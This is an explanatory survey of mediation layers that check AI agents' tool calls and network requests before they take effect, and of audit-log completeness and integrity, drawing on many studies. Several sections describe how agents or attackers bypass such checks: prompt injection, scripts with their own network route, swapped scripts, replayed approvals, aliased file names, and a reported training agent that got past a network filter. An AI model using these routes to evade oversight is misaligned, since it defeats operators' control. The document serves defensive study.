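# Decision points in front of AI agent actions: refusal before effect and the completeness of audit records

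## Agents, decision points and audit records: the background

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by using other software, for example to search files, run commands, send email or place orders. These actions affect real accounts and recipients, so an operator may route them through a layer of software that allows, holds or refuses each one before it takes effect, and that keeps a log. Such a layer can guarantee that no action goes ahead without a prior decision to allow it, that the log is a full account of the decisions and actions, or both.

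### From text to effect

A language model only produces output. For an application to act on that output, it gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. When a task requires a tool, the model's output includes a *tool call*, a structured request that software outside the model carries out. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and the list of tools, receives a tool call, runs its own code with the call's arguments, sends the code's output back to the model, and receives either a final answer or more calls. One response may contain several calls, each with an identifier that links it to its output.

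Suppose the agent's task is to email a contract. The model outputs the name of a tool, `send_email`, with a recipient and a text. No email exists yet. An ordinary function in the application then reads the arguments and hands a message to a mail server, which delivers it. The delivery is the *effect*, meaning the change or disclosure outside the agent that a tool call or network request causes. The definition includes disclosure because even a request that only reads can do harm. For example, an agent that fetches a web page can pass confidential text to the page's owner in the URL.

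Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same division of labour, in which the model "never runs anything on its own". A check can conveniently go between the request and its execution, before the action has had any effect. The request is structured data, so a program can read the tool and its arguments directly instead of inferring them from prose. The application has to return a result to the model anyway, so it can return a refusal through the same channel, and the agent can try another way.

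A *mediation layer* is software that sits between an agent and its tools or network and receives each request before it is carried out. A mediation layer on outbound network traffic is an *egress proxy*. Some tool calls don't pass through the operator's own code before they run. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, web fetching and code execution, on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the response reaches the application. In those cases, a check inside the application would run too late to prevent the operation.

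### Deciding and enforcing

A check judges a request, then lets it through or stops it. The security literature has separate names for the components that do these two jobs. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a policy *decision point* as the component that makes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies, and a policy *enforcement point* as the component that enforces those decisions when a request for a protected resource arrives. One program may do both jobs.

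*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) separates the decision to allow an action from the enforcement of that decision. When the agent attempts an action, a monitor assembles a description of it, including the type of action, the tool's arguments and the context of the message. The monitor passes this description to a policy engine, a separate program that evaluates logical rules and returns allow or deny. The monitor then releases an allowed action to the tool. It blocks a denied action before it reaches the tool, and the caller receives an explanation. The paper's example is a prompt injection, an attack in which text that the agent reads contains hostile instructions. The agent tries to send an email outside the organisation, the engine finds that a rule forbids it, and the monitor blocks the message before it is sent.

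Deciding whether to allow a request and enforcing that decision can fail separately. A sound decision has no effect if the request can reach the tool by a path that the enforcement point does not control. An enforcement point that controls every path will still carry out a bad decision.

The decision point can also be a person. The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, allows models to discover and invoke tools automatically but recommends that a human always be able to deny an invocation. Waiting for a person's answer is one reason a layer may need to be able to hold a request as well as allow or refuse it. *Kairos* (2026) gives another reason. A monitor that can only release or refuse an effect has to decide when the agent proposes it, and may have too little information at that point. The *Kairos* monitor can instead keep the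 effect in a staging area and postpone the decision until the effect would become irreversible.

### The reference monitor

The idea of a checkpoint that every request must pass is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and its advisers worried about the "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to seize control of the machine. Anderson (1972) proposed the *reference monitor* as a defence in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. It checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

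The threat also applies fairly well to agents. An agent, too, has legitimate access, and it composes its actions as it goes, sometimes influenced by text an attacker has planted.

Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism:

- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs escapes the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
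- It must be tamper-proof, since a mechanism that an attacker can alter guarantees nothing.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, or that it always runs.

The last requirement is the most demanding. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study, Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) equated it with requiring that the mechanism be capable of proof.

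Anderson showed what the requirements exclude by applying them to a computer of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. Its hardware resembled a reference monitor in that it confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement suspended, so the check did not always run. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

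Some current agent designs would have trouble meeting Anderson's third requirement. *AgentBouncer* (2026) mediates system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, and cites the reference monitor as its model. However, its decisions depend partly on a large language model, which it uses to assess whether each access is necessary and safe. No one can analyse such a model exhaustively. The component that blocks the call may still be small and verifiable, so this kind of design can meet the requirement at the enforcement point but not at the decision point.

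Anderson stated explicitly that the reference monitor concept assumes that the system knows who its users are, that physical premises and communication lines are secure, and that the hardware works. The three requirements also do not include record-keeping, so a reference monitor that kept no log could satisfy all of them.

### Records, hashes and signatures

An *audit record* is an entry that software writes about an event: who or what acted, what the action was, when it happened and, if known, how it ended. A log is a collection of such entries. For a single action, a mediation layer may write an *authorization record* when it allows the action and an *outcome record* with the result after the action has run.

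*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a made-up teaching example in which a firm's agent emails a document to an outside recipient. The agent's log entry records the request. It lists a transaction identifier, the agent's name and version, the user it acted for, the tool, the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment, the permission that covers the email, and the time, 10:02:14. Two other systems recorded the approval and the effect. The server that issues permissions logged the user's approval at 10:02:11, and the firm's mail gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15.

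Sources disagree somewhat about how much an entry should contain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to record inputs, parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Many logs contain far less. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that queries a database. The log shows that a call took place but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor cannot reconstruct the action.

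The fingerprint in Zhao's specimen is a *cryptographic hash*. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a different one. With a sound function, nobody can in practice find two different inputs that share a hash. In Zhao's case, the mail gateway computes the hash of the attachment it delivers. If that hash equals the one in the agent's entry, the auditor can establish that both entries concern the same file without opening it. But hashing requires no secret, so anyone who can alter a file can also compute the hash of the altered version. A hash therefore protects data only if the attacker cannot replace the hash too.

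A *digital signature* is a value that a signer computes from data using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the data. If the check succeeds, someone with access to the secret key signed exactly those data, but the data may still be false, and the signer may not be the key's owner.

### Four properties

In a hypothetical case, a firm's agent sends 1,000 requests in one day through a gateway, which serves as its mediation layer. The gateway refuses 40 and allows 960. Each allowed request succeeds and has exactly one effect, which the receiving service logs. The gateway keeps its own log.

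*Mediation coverage* is the share of an agent's effects that pass through the mediation layer, and so the share that the layer could stop. The invented firm cannot calculate it from the gateway's counts alone, because they include only requests that reached the gateway. If the agent also ran a script with its own network connection, the script's effects would belong in the total but would be missing from the gateway's counts.

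The total is hard to establish in practice. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that one action by an agent may trigger effects across several tools, other agents and outside services. In their example, an assistant preparing a report discloses records to another party if it processes them on a hosted service instead of locally, even before anyone sends the report. The level at which the layer sits also matters. According to *Kairos*, a monitor at the point where the application dispatches tool calls detects only the actions that the agent declares. One declared action, such as running a program, may contain many undeclared ones. The invented firm avoids this difficulty only because the example assumes one effect per allowed request.

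*Decision-before-effect* is the property that no mediated effect occurs unless a decision to allow it came first. It concerns only the order of events, so a gateway that approved every request without checking it would still have the property. An alarm that detects a suspicious email and alerts an administrator does not have it, however fast the alarm is. *AgentBouncer* similarly distinguishes a reference monitor from tools that observe events and react afterwards. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a procedure with this property. The monitor suspends the tool call, works out what state the system would be in after the call, and tests that projected state against the policy. If the state is acceptable, the tool runs and the projected state becomes the monitor's current state. If not, the monitor blocks the call, discards the projected state and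 sends the agent an explanation.

*Record completeness* is the property that every event in a stated scope has a record. Whether a log is complete therefore depends on the scope. The invented firm's log needs an entry for each of the 40 refusals if the scope is the gateway's decisions, but for none of them if the scope is the agent's effects. *Auditable Agents* proposes a wide scope of "policy-relevant actions", which includes tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and handing work to other agents. Financial auditors have long used the same notion of completeness. As Zhao notes, the auditing standard ISA 315 separates completeness, that every event has an entry, from occurrence, that the recorded events took place. A log with an entry for an email that nobody sent fails on occurrence but can still be complete.

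*Record integrity* means that nobody has altered the records present in a log since they were written. Hashes, signatures and hash chains, in which each record contains the hash of the one before, make a log *tamper-evident*. Someone can still change a record, but a checker can detect the change. Integrity doesn't rule out mistakes in the original entry. If the gateway enters the wrong recipient and nobody changes the entry afterwards, the record has kept its integrity.

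## Where the layer sits and what it changes

An operator can place a mediation layer inside the agent's program, in front of its tools, on the network, or in the operating system. The position determines which effects the layer can stop and how much it relies on the agent's program to send it requests. It also affects what happens in an outage. A layer *fails closed* if actions it cannot check do not go ahead, and *fails open* if they do.

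### A hook inside the agent framework

Developers usually build agents on a framework, a software library that calls the model, reads its output and runs the tools. A *hook* is extra code at the point where the framework is about to run a tool. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that uses a hook. Its client library modifies the framework while the program runs, so a developer only has to add two lines to the agent's code. When the model's response contains a tool call, the library sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate gateway and suspends the agent until the gateway returns allow, block or pending. A pending call goes to a human reviewer. The library polls for the reviewer's decision every two seconds for up to five minutes, and the agent makes no other model or tool calls in the meantime.

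FORGE, the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, also adds code at chosen points in the framework. Some of this code only records events and the earlier messages or results each depended on. The rest suspends an action and requests a verdict.

A hook has access to more context than a layer further out, so it can relate each call to the conversation so far. FORGE can therefore allow an email based on a public document but block the same call if the agent has also read a secret file and an untrusted web page. The check is also quick. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls on a local deployment, whereas a model's response typically takes at least a second.

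The weakness of a hook is that it runs only if the program reaches the instrumented code. Yuan and colleagues treat the library and the gateway as trusted, and state that Aegis does not defend against calls made outside the instrumented client. FORGE's guarantee assumes that every action the policy covers reaches the monitor before it takes effect, and that the facts given to the policy describe events accurately. The instrumentation therefore has to cover every channel to the outside world and every place where a relevant event can arise. If it misses a channel, actions pass through unchecked. Missing an event is also harmful, though less obviously. For example, if the agent reads a secret file by an unrecorded route, the monitor will evaluate a later email as if the agent had never read the file.

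The systems' test results measure how well each system judged the calls it received, but not what share of an agent's effects would reach it in a real deployment. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a suite that its developers curated, and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, FORGE cut attack success from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agents completed only 62.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.7% with a protective prompt alone.

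In *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) raises the more basic objection that a safety library in the agent's process has the same privileges as the agent, so code under the agent's influence can skip or alter the check no matter how much the library is improved. A model that can only emit tool calls cannot do this, but many agents have a tool that runs code. Aegis partly answers the objection by putting its decision point in a separate gateway, but its enforcement point, the library that acts on the gateway's decision, remains inside the agent's program.

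That split also matters when the gateway doesn't respond, because the agent's side then determines what happens. Waldrep reports in *Webhook vs Egress* that when a policy service times out, some platforms refuse the action, while others allow it to keep the agent responsive. Waldrep develops a competing product, an egress proxy, but the point doesn't depend on that product.

### A proxy in front of the tool servers

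Many tools run as separate programs, called tool servers, that agents contact through the Model Context Protocol. An operator can put a proxy between the agents and the servers. Son argues that the protocol is a better place for a check than the framework, because agents built on different frameworks all call tools the same way. One proxy can therefore serve all of them, and its checks still apply if a developer switches frameworks.

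The proxy receives each tool's name and arguments on the way out and the result on the way back, so it can also inspect results for hostile instructions. It doesn't receive the conversation unless the agent's program sends it. The agent's code can stay as it is, but someone must configure the agent to contact the proxy instead of the servers. The protocol does not enforce this setup, and Son notes that its specification does not require an application to run a safety check before it calls a tool.

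Effects can occur outside the proxy's control on both sides. On the agent's side, tools built into the framework never use the protocol, and a program that the agent starts may open its own connections. On the other side, the proxy cannot control what the server does with an approved call. Zhou and Zhang give the case of a tool that begins forwarding data to an external service while its name and accepted arguments stay the same. The proxy would still admit the call. AgentBound, one of the systems they survey, restricts the tool server's own process, which can address the gap on the server's side.

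If the servers accept connections only from the proxy, a proxy outage stops all tool use through the protocol, so the system fails closed without special programming. If the servers also accept direct connections, the agent may still reach them while the proxy is down.

### An egress proxy

An egress proxy covers network requests regardless of which framework or tool produced them, including requests from a script, which a monitor at the point of tool dispatch can miss. Waldrep recommends giving the agent no direct internet access and routing every outbound request and response through the proxy, which can check requests for leaked passwords and responses for planted instructions. Enforcement does not depend on the agent's program, but the network must block every other route out, or requests can bypass the proxy.

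However, the proxy has less information about what a request means. A network request contains an address and some data, but not necessarily the purpose or the user it serves. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, a system for browser agents that links actions such as making a purchase to the web requests that carry them out. Its decisions can be only as precise as those links. The proxy can read the contents of encrypted traffic only if the operator has set it up to decrypt them.

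Some effects never cross the network boundary. An agent sends nothing through the proxy when it deletes a local file, or when it runs inside a company's hosted sales or document system and changes records there. Waldrep also points out that an egress proxy cannot determine whether an agent is using an identity it should not have, and concludes that most serious deployments end up with both a hook and an egress proxy. This seems right, because the hook can provide context for requests that the proxy cannot interpret, and the proxy can stop requests that never reach the hook.

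When an egress proxy is an agent's only route to the network, a proxy failure cuts the agent off, and an operator will notice quickly. A hook that fails open, however, can leave an agent unprotected while everything appears to work.

### Making the check compulsory

With a hook alone, a request that skips the check works just as well as one that passes it. Two measures change this.

Network isolation removes the route around the check, so unchecked requests do not arrive as long as the isolation is sound. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter meant to keep it off the live internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

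The other measure is to keep credentials, such as passwords and access keys, out of the agent. The layer holds them and supplies one only after approving a request. If the agent bypasses the layer, its request lacks a valid credential and the service rejects it. FORGE can add a credential to an approved web request on the server side. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter scheme, SUDP, in which the user approves a standardised description of an operation. A custodian that holds the credentials then checks the approval and carries out the matching operation itself.

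Withholding credentials and isolation each cover a gap in the other. An agent without credentials can still disclose data to a site that needs no login, such as an attacker's own server, but isolation blocks that route. If the agent can legitimately reach a service for one purpose and then use it for another, isolation doesn't help, but a missing credential prevents the misuse.

Waldrep instead lets the agent keep its keys but gives it no network access, while the proxy has network access but none of the agent's keys. This keeps the proxy from becoming a store of secrets that someone could steal, but if a route out opens by mistake, the agent already has the keys to use it.

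Suppose the invented firm's agent runs a script that sends 5 requests to outside services, bypassing the gateway, and each request has one effect. The services' logs now show 965 effects, of which 960 passed through the gateway, so mediation coverage is 960/965, or about 99.5%. The gateway's log is unchanged, with 1,000 requests. Decision-before-effect still holds because it concerns only mediated effects.

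The figure of 99.5% is not reassuring, because the 5 effects are not a random sample of what the agent does. An attacker who can choose the route will use the open one for requests that the gateway would refuse. The firm could close the direct route, which would make the 5 requests fail, or redirect the script through the gateway, which would then evaluate all 1,005 requests.

### Enforcement below the agent

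The kernel is the core of an operating system, and programs need it to access files and the network. The processor prevents ordinary programs from altering the kernel, so a check placed there does not rely on the agent's program to run it. Son built a gateway that performs such checks into the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. Agents run there in a sandbox, where a program can use only the functions that its host offers. Every call to a sandbox function with a side effect goes through the gateway.

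Son also tested how complete this arrangement was. A test program enumerated 59 paths from agents to the system. Of these, 43 pass through the gateway, and 10 need no decision because they only read descriptive information or touch no protected resource. The remaining 6 reach resources without a check. Son discloses them as unfinished work and withdraws an earlier claim of 123 paths with complete mediation. These path counts do not give mediation coverage, which is a share of effects, because one unchecked path could carry most of an agent's effects or none.

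Governed MCP uses a language model to check each tool call. It fails closed, so if the model is unavailable, it denies every tool call on the system until the model recovers. The gateway checks one call at a time, at about 360 milliseconds each, so it can process roughly 2.8 calls per second, and one busy agent can delay all the others. The other checks and the log entry together take 11.3 microseconds.

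Putting the check in the kernel makes it hard to avoid but does not improve its decisions. On 101 tool calls that Son labelled, the gateway let through 7 of the 37 dangerous ones and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. The design also does poorly on Anderson's requirement of a small, verifiable mechanism, since the Anima kernel has about 194,000 lines of code. A flaw elsewhere in the kernel could defeat the gateway, and Son excludes such flaws from the threat model. The sandbox also depends on a compiler to confine the agent's code correctly.

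*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system designed to withstand a hostile cloud operator as well as a hostile agent. Omega runs agents in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor protects from the cloud operator. Inside the virtual machine, a trusted monitor has the highest privilege, the platform and its policy engine come next, and the agents have the lowest. Agents have no direct access to the network or storage. They must contact tools and other agents through the platform, where the policy engine rejects or forwards each message.

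Omega also offers *attestation*, a hardware-rooted, signed report of which software is running. Users can check this report before sending any data to confirm that the expected layer is running, which matters when someone else operates the machine.

Omega validates external components such as tools, but it assumes that they keep behaving as validated and does not defend against a later compromise. It does not defend against denial of service either. A cloud operator can shut the machine down or drop its traffic, but this stops the agents' outside actions without freeing them from the policy. The evidence for the design is also incomplete, because the prototype lacked the hardware privilege levels that are supposed to protect the policy engine from the agents. Bodea and colleagues measured performance without them and estimated their overhead separately.

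### A bounded agent and a trusted layer

A compulsory mediation layer limits a hijacked agent to the actions the layer allows, whereas without one the agent can do anything its credentials and connections permit. This limit holds whatever the attacker has persuaded the model to do, so the operator does not need to predict the model's behaviour. How much protection the layer gives depends on its policy. For example, if the policy lets the agent email any customer, a hijacked agent can email all of them.

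In exchange, the operator has to trust the layer. An error in the policy affects every agent behind it. The layer is also worth attacking, particularly if it holds the credentials for many services, because whoever controls it can use those credentials and approve their own requests. The agent itself may be able to attack the layer if its permissions extend to the layer's files. FORGE's guarantee excludes policies that allow actions that could compromise the monitor, such as changing the policy itself. An operator who wants that guarantee must therefore keep the policy and the monitor out of the agent's reach.

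The layer is also a new point of failure. An attacker who can overload it can switch off the protection if it fails open, or halt every agent that depends on it if it fails closed. Aegis and Governed MCP limit how many requests each agent may make in a given time, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### A measured comparison

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured how much protection each of several controls adds. The tested system places a policy gate and a separate executor between an agent and a Windows computer. The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised dangerous operations, 31 attacks on the approval process and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. Jing compared eight variants, from direct execution with no check to the full system inside an operating-system sandbox. The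 sandbox limits where a process can write, whatever the gate decides.

The main measure is the share of disguised attacks that a variant permits. Five of the 122 could not have run on the computer in any case, which leaves 117.

| Variant | Attacks permitted, of 117 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full architecture without the sandbox | 36 | 30.8% |
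| Full architecture with the sandbox, as deployed | 9 | 7.7% |

The last two variants differ only in the sandbox, so the sandbox accounts for the fall from 30.8% to 7.7%. It probably helps because it restricts the action as it happens, however the command is worded. The policy gate acts earlier and judges only a description of the action, which an attacker can phrase in many ways. A further check, that the file about to run is the one the gate approved, made no difference to this measure because it addresses a different attack.

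Jing also tested whether instructions alone would be enough. Three models received a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action, and each judged 150 of the cases five times. Of 59 disguised attacks, Claude Opus 5 permitted 53, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59. These counts are high partly because the study treats a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone could approve itself. GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its calls, and a dependable human reviewer could have refused some of those requests. However, the study counts the gate's own requests for approval in the same way. The models were also inconsistent, with the five answers to a case agreeing only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time even at the setting that minimises randomness.

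The deployed system also refused 6 of the 54 normal tasks, or 11.1%. The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox blocked them because it allowed writing in fewer places than the gate's rules did. An operator could presumably avoid some of these refusals by making the two sets of limits match. With the prompt alone, Claude Opus 5 failed to carry out 1 of 30 harmless tasks and the other two models carried out all of theirs, but this comparison is rough because the samples differ.

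When Jing deliberately introduced faults, the system failed closed in 87.5% of the tests. It also slowed down as its log grew, because some checks searched the log for earlier approvals. With 50,000 entries, looking up the oldest approval took 676 milliseconds, or 228 after Jing improved the search. A layer that consults its own log can therefore become a bottleneck through normal use. The study also found that the log could lose entries, a problem that attack-success figures would not reveal.

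These results need some caution. One independent researcher designed the system, wrote the benchmark and ran the tests, all on a single Windows computer. The 7.7% is based partly on a model of how the sandbox would behave, because not every case was run. With only 117 attacks, its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.1% to 14.0%. The false denial rate was 20.4% before Jing reviewed the cases and found that the model had wrongly treated five read-only tasks as attempts to write.

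Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, 5 (7.6%) took effect. That rate is close to the modelled 7.7%, but none of the 5 attacks predicted to take effect did so. A direct comparison of 88 attacks with the sandbox on and off is more convincing. Turning it off changed 45 of them from refused to executed, and none changed in the other direction. This supports the claim that the sandbox matters a great deal, at least on this computer, more firmly than it supports the exact modelled rate.

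## How a request is judged and tied to what runs

Disguised attacks got past the policy gate in Jing's tests because the gate checked only a description of each action. A request names a file, program or address, and other software later determines what that name refers to. A decision based on the name gives no protection if the name turns out to refer to something else.

### The path of one request

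*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes Zero-Trust Agent Cells, a mediation layer for coding agents. Each agent runs in a sandbox (the *cell*) whose only outside connection is to a separate program (the *broker*). The broker carries out permitted operations itself and returns the results.

Suppose an agent asks to read `notes.txt`. The broker first authenticates the sender. Each cell signs its requests with its own secret key and includes the time and a number it uses only once. By checking all three, the broker can reject requests from another program that impersonates the agent or resends an old request. The agent also attaches a free-text explanation, which the broker shows to human reviewers but never uses in its decision.

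Next, the broker *resolves* the request, which means finding the object the operation would act on. On many systems one file can be an alias for another, so `notes.txt` may lead to a file of passwords. The broker follows the alias and records the identity number the file system gives the real file. It also resolves a program name to a specific executable, and a web address to a specific host and port.

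The broker then applies the policy to the resolved object and allows, holds or refuses the request. The default policy requires approval for likely password files, so the broker holds this request and gives the agent an identifier for it. The reviewer sees the name of the password file instead of `notes.txt`. If the reviewer approves, the agent sends the request again with the identifier, and the broker reads the file.

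Jing's gate has the same three outcomes, and it refuses a held request if nobody answers within a fixed time. It also accepts structured requests, in which the agent picks an operation from a fixed list and gives full file paths. The gate can judge these without interpreting a shell command.

### Fixed rules and task-specific rules

In Commey's system, the operator writes the policy before the agent starts. The default set has 26 rules about file paths, and the first rule that matches a path applies. If no rule matches, the broker allows access to any file in the agent's workspace, including sensitive files that no rule covers. By contrast, the agent can reach only the network addresses on a list.

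Fixed rules are quick and predictable, but they can't take the user's task into account. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a tool that sends money. The agent needs it if the user asks to refund whoever paid them last week. If the user only asks for a summary of their inbox, any payment is unauthorized. A fixed rule has to allow payments in both cases or forbid them in both, unless it sends every payment to a person for approval.

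Sapien, a policy engine developed at Google, uses a language model to write a new policy for each task. The model initially receives only the user's request and the tool documentation, which keeps hostile text in emails and web pages away from it. For the refund, the policy can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount on last week's list. Ordinary code checks these conditions in under a millisecond. A policy can also ask a language model a narrow question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. Planted text could make that model answer wrongly, but the other conditions would still apply.

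Some requests leave the details to another source, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list". Sapien lets the agent fetch the list, then writes the rest of the policy from its contents. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore widen the policy. Tiffany and colleagues accept this because the user chose to delegate to the list, and an attacker who can edit it could add a malicious task anyway.

Sapien was tested under the assumption that an attacker already controls the agent completely. An attack counted as ruled out if the policy allowed no sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, while task-specific lists of permitted tools ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%. The gap was wider on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, where the attacks misused tools that the task itself needed. Sapien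 ruled out 64.6% of those 212 attacks, and the lists ruled out 32.4%. Most of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of some content, such as a false statement in a report that the agent was supposed to write.

These figures do not account for the model's own ability to resist an attack, so they are not comparable with FORGE's AgentDojo result, which came from running attacks against working agents.

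With Sapien, agents completed only 1 to 5 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than they did without a policy. Some tasks failed because the model had written the policy before seeing the data. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database had "London Luxury". Sapien also increased the average time for a Toolathlon task from 548 to 679 seconds.

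### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Sapien's refund rule depends on what the agent has already read. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that some policies need this kind of memory of earlier steps. In its example, an agent diagnosing a failed software release may select an unreviewed version, record a review, and direct users to the selected version. Doing all three in that order is safe, but skipping the review exposes users to unreviewed code.

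The safe run and the unsafe run end in the same action, a release, but only the safe run includes a review beforehand. A check based only on the current action has the same result in both runs, so it either blocks the safe release or allows the unsafe one. A monitor that also records whether a review has taken place can distinguish them.

Zhu and Wang tested a mechanism with such a memory on 48 pairs of harmless and harmful runs. It completed every harmless run and prevented the forbidden outcome in every harmful one. The researchers used a small formal model and defined its every action and state in advance, so the tests do not show how well an operator could write such definitions for a real business.

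### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that if a monitor watches a run one action at a time and can only stop it, then every policy it can enforce is a *safety property*. A run that violates such a policy does so at a definite point, and nothing afterwards can undo the breach. More exactly, if a run σ violates the policy, then σ has a finite beginning τ such that every run starting with τ also violates it. The monitor enforces the policy by stopping the run before the last action of the shortest such τ.

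Schneider described these policies with *security automata*. An automaton has a set of states, each with a list of permitted actions and the state that each action leads to. The monitor follows the run from state to state and stops the run if the current state does not permit the next action. In the release example, the state "unreviewed" would not permit a release, and the automaton would leave that state only when the agent records a review.

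Basin and colleagues (2012) list history-based access control, which includes rules like this one, among the policies a monitor can enforce. The breach happens at the release, and the monitor can detect it using only events that have already occurred.

*Enforceable Security Policies* explains that whether information flows in one run depends on other possible runs, but a monitor observes only the current run. Suppose an agent must not reveal anything about a salary file to outsiders, and it reads the file and then emails the word "yes" to a stranger. Whether the email reveals anything depends on whether the agent would have sent a different answer had the file been different. An operator can substitute a stricter rule, such as no outside email after the agent has read the file. That rule is a safety property, but it also blocks harmless emails.

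A monitor that can only stop a run cannot make the agent act. It cannot enforce a rule such as "the agent must eventually answer the customer", because any unfinished run might still satisfy that rule. Sapien has the same limit. It can prevent unauthorised calls, but planted text could still cause the agent to abandon its task.

Schneider's result does not cover a mediation layer that can suppress single actions or insert its own. Such a layer can enforce some policies that are not safety properties, but it still observes only one run, so it cannot enforce information-flow policies.

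### The thing judged and the thing executed

Even a simple safety property holds only if the action the monitor judged is the action that takes place. Suppose the invented firm's gateway approves an email to "Maria" after finding her address in the contact list. Before the mail server looks up the name again, someone changes the entry to an outside address. The gateway's decision was sound, but the email goes to the wrong person. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* gap. The firm can close it by having the gateway judge the address rather than the name, and pass that address to the mail server.

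Commey traces many published exploits against coding agents to gaps of this kind. In each case a check approved a name, such as a file path or the text of a command, and software later resolved that name to something else. File systems have had this problem for decades. Agents make it worse because an attacker who controls an agent can have it create the misleading names.

Resolving the name before the decision closes only part of the gap, because the name could refer to something else by the time the operation runs. Commey's broker therefore checks again when the name is used. When it opens a file for reading, it compares the file's identity number with that of the file it judged, and fails the request if they differ.

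A program that the broker starts can open files by itself, so the broker also runs each program in a sandbox generated from the same policy. The sandbox prevents the program from starting other processes, so none can keep running and alter files while the broker handles a later request. These measures do not cover changes made by software outside the system, such as the developer's own editor.

Jing's first version compared only the description of an action with the approved description, so an agent could get a script approved and then replace its contents. In two of seven tests of this attack, the altered script deleted a decoy file. After Jing tied approval to the script's exact bytes, none of the seven altered scripts ran. On the benchmark's attacks of this kind, a final comparison just before execution raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

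### Approvals that work once

The gap between check and use is longest when a person makes the decision, because minutes may pass before the action runs. Commey's system ties each approval to the cell, the tool, the exact arguments and the resolved object. When the agent presents the approval, the broker resolves the request again and compares the result with what the reviewer approved. An approval expires after ten minutes, and the broker accepts it only once.

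An earlier version of the system tied approvals only to the arguments. An agent could get approval to read a harmless file, redirect the file's name to a secret file, and use the approval to read that. Similarly, it could add material to a set of code changes after the reviewer had approved it. Seven of the eight flaws Commey found while building the tests and reviewing the code were gaps between a name and an object, which the system was designed to remove. The binding is still incomplete for some operations that combine or rewrite versions of code.

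If an approval works more than once, an agent can obtain it for one harmless-looking action and then repeat that action at will. Jing's system originally blocked 77.8% of replay attempts, and it blocked 100% once approvals were single-use. The defect was hard to notice because a replayed approval produced an ordinary verdict, and only a test that used an approval twice revealed it. In the corrected system, the component that runs the action also marks the approval as used, so a failure in later record-keeping cannot make it valid again.

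### Seventy-four attacks

Commey tested the complete system with 74 attacks, ten of which reproduced the mechanisms of publicly disclosed incidents. The attacks involved files, programs, network requests, forged or repeated requests, approvals, and attempts to bypass the broker. For each attack, Commey checked whether the attacker's goal had been achieved, such as a secret reaching an outside service, and did not rely on the broker's own report.

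Two of the comparison systems resemble common protections. One is a tool allowlist, which checks requests against lists of permitted commands and addresses. The other adds a sandbox that limits where the agent's commands can write and blocks their network access, but lets them read any file.

| System | Attacks that succeeded, of 74 | Held for review | Benign operations completed, of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
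| Direct access | 74 | 0 | 46 |
| Tool allowlist | 66 | 0 | 46 |
| Allowlist with command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 46 |
| Broker without the cell | 12 | 13 | 43 |
| Full system | 2 | 14 | 43 |

The full system blocked the remaining 58 attacks outright. It stopped ten attacks that the broker without the cell did not, and all ten went around the broker.

Part of the full system's advantage over the allowlists comes from the choice of attacks. Of the 74 attacks, 21 targeted authentication, approvals or the confinement of the agent's own process, and neither allowlist system had any defence against these. Of the other 53, the allowlist with a sandbox failed to stop 35 and the full system failed to stop 2, so most of the advantage remains.

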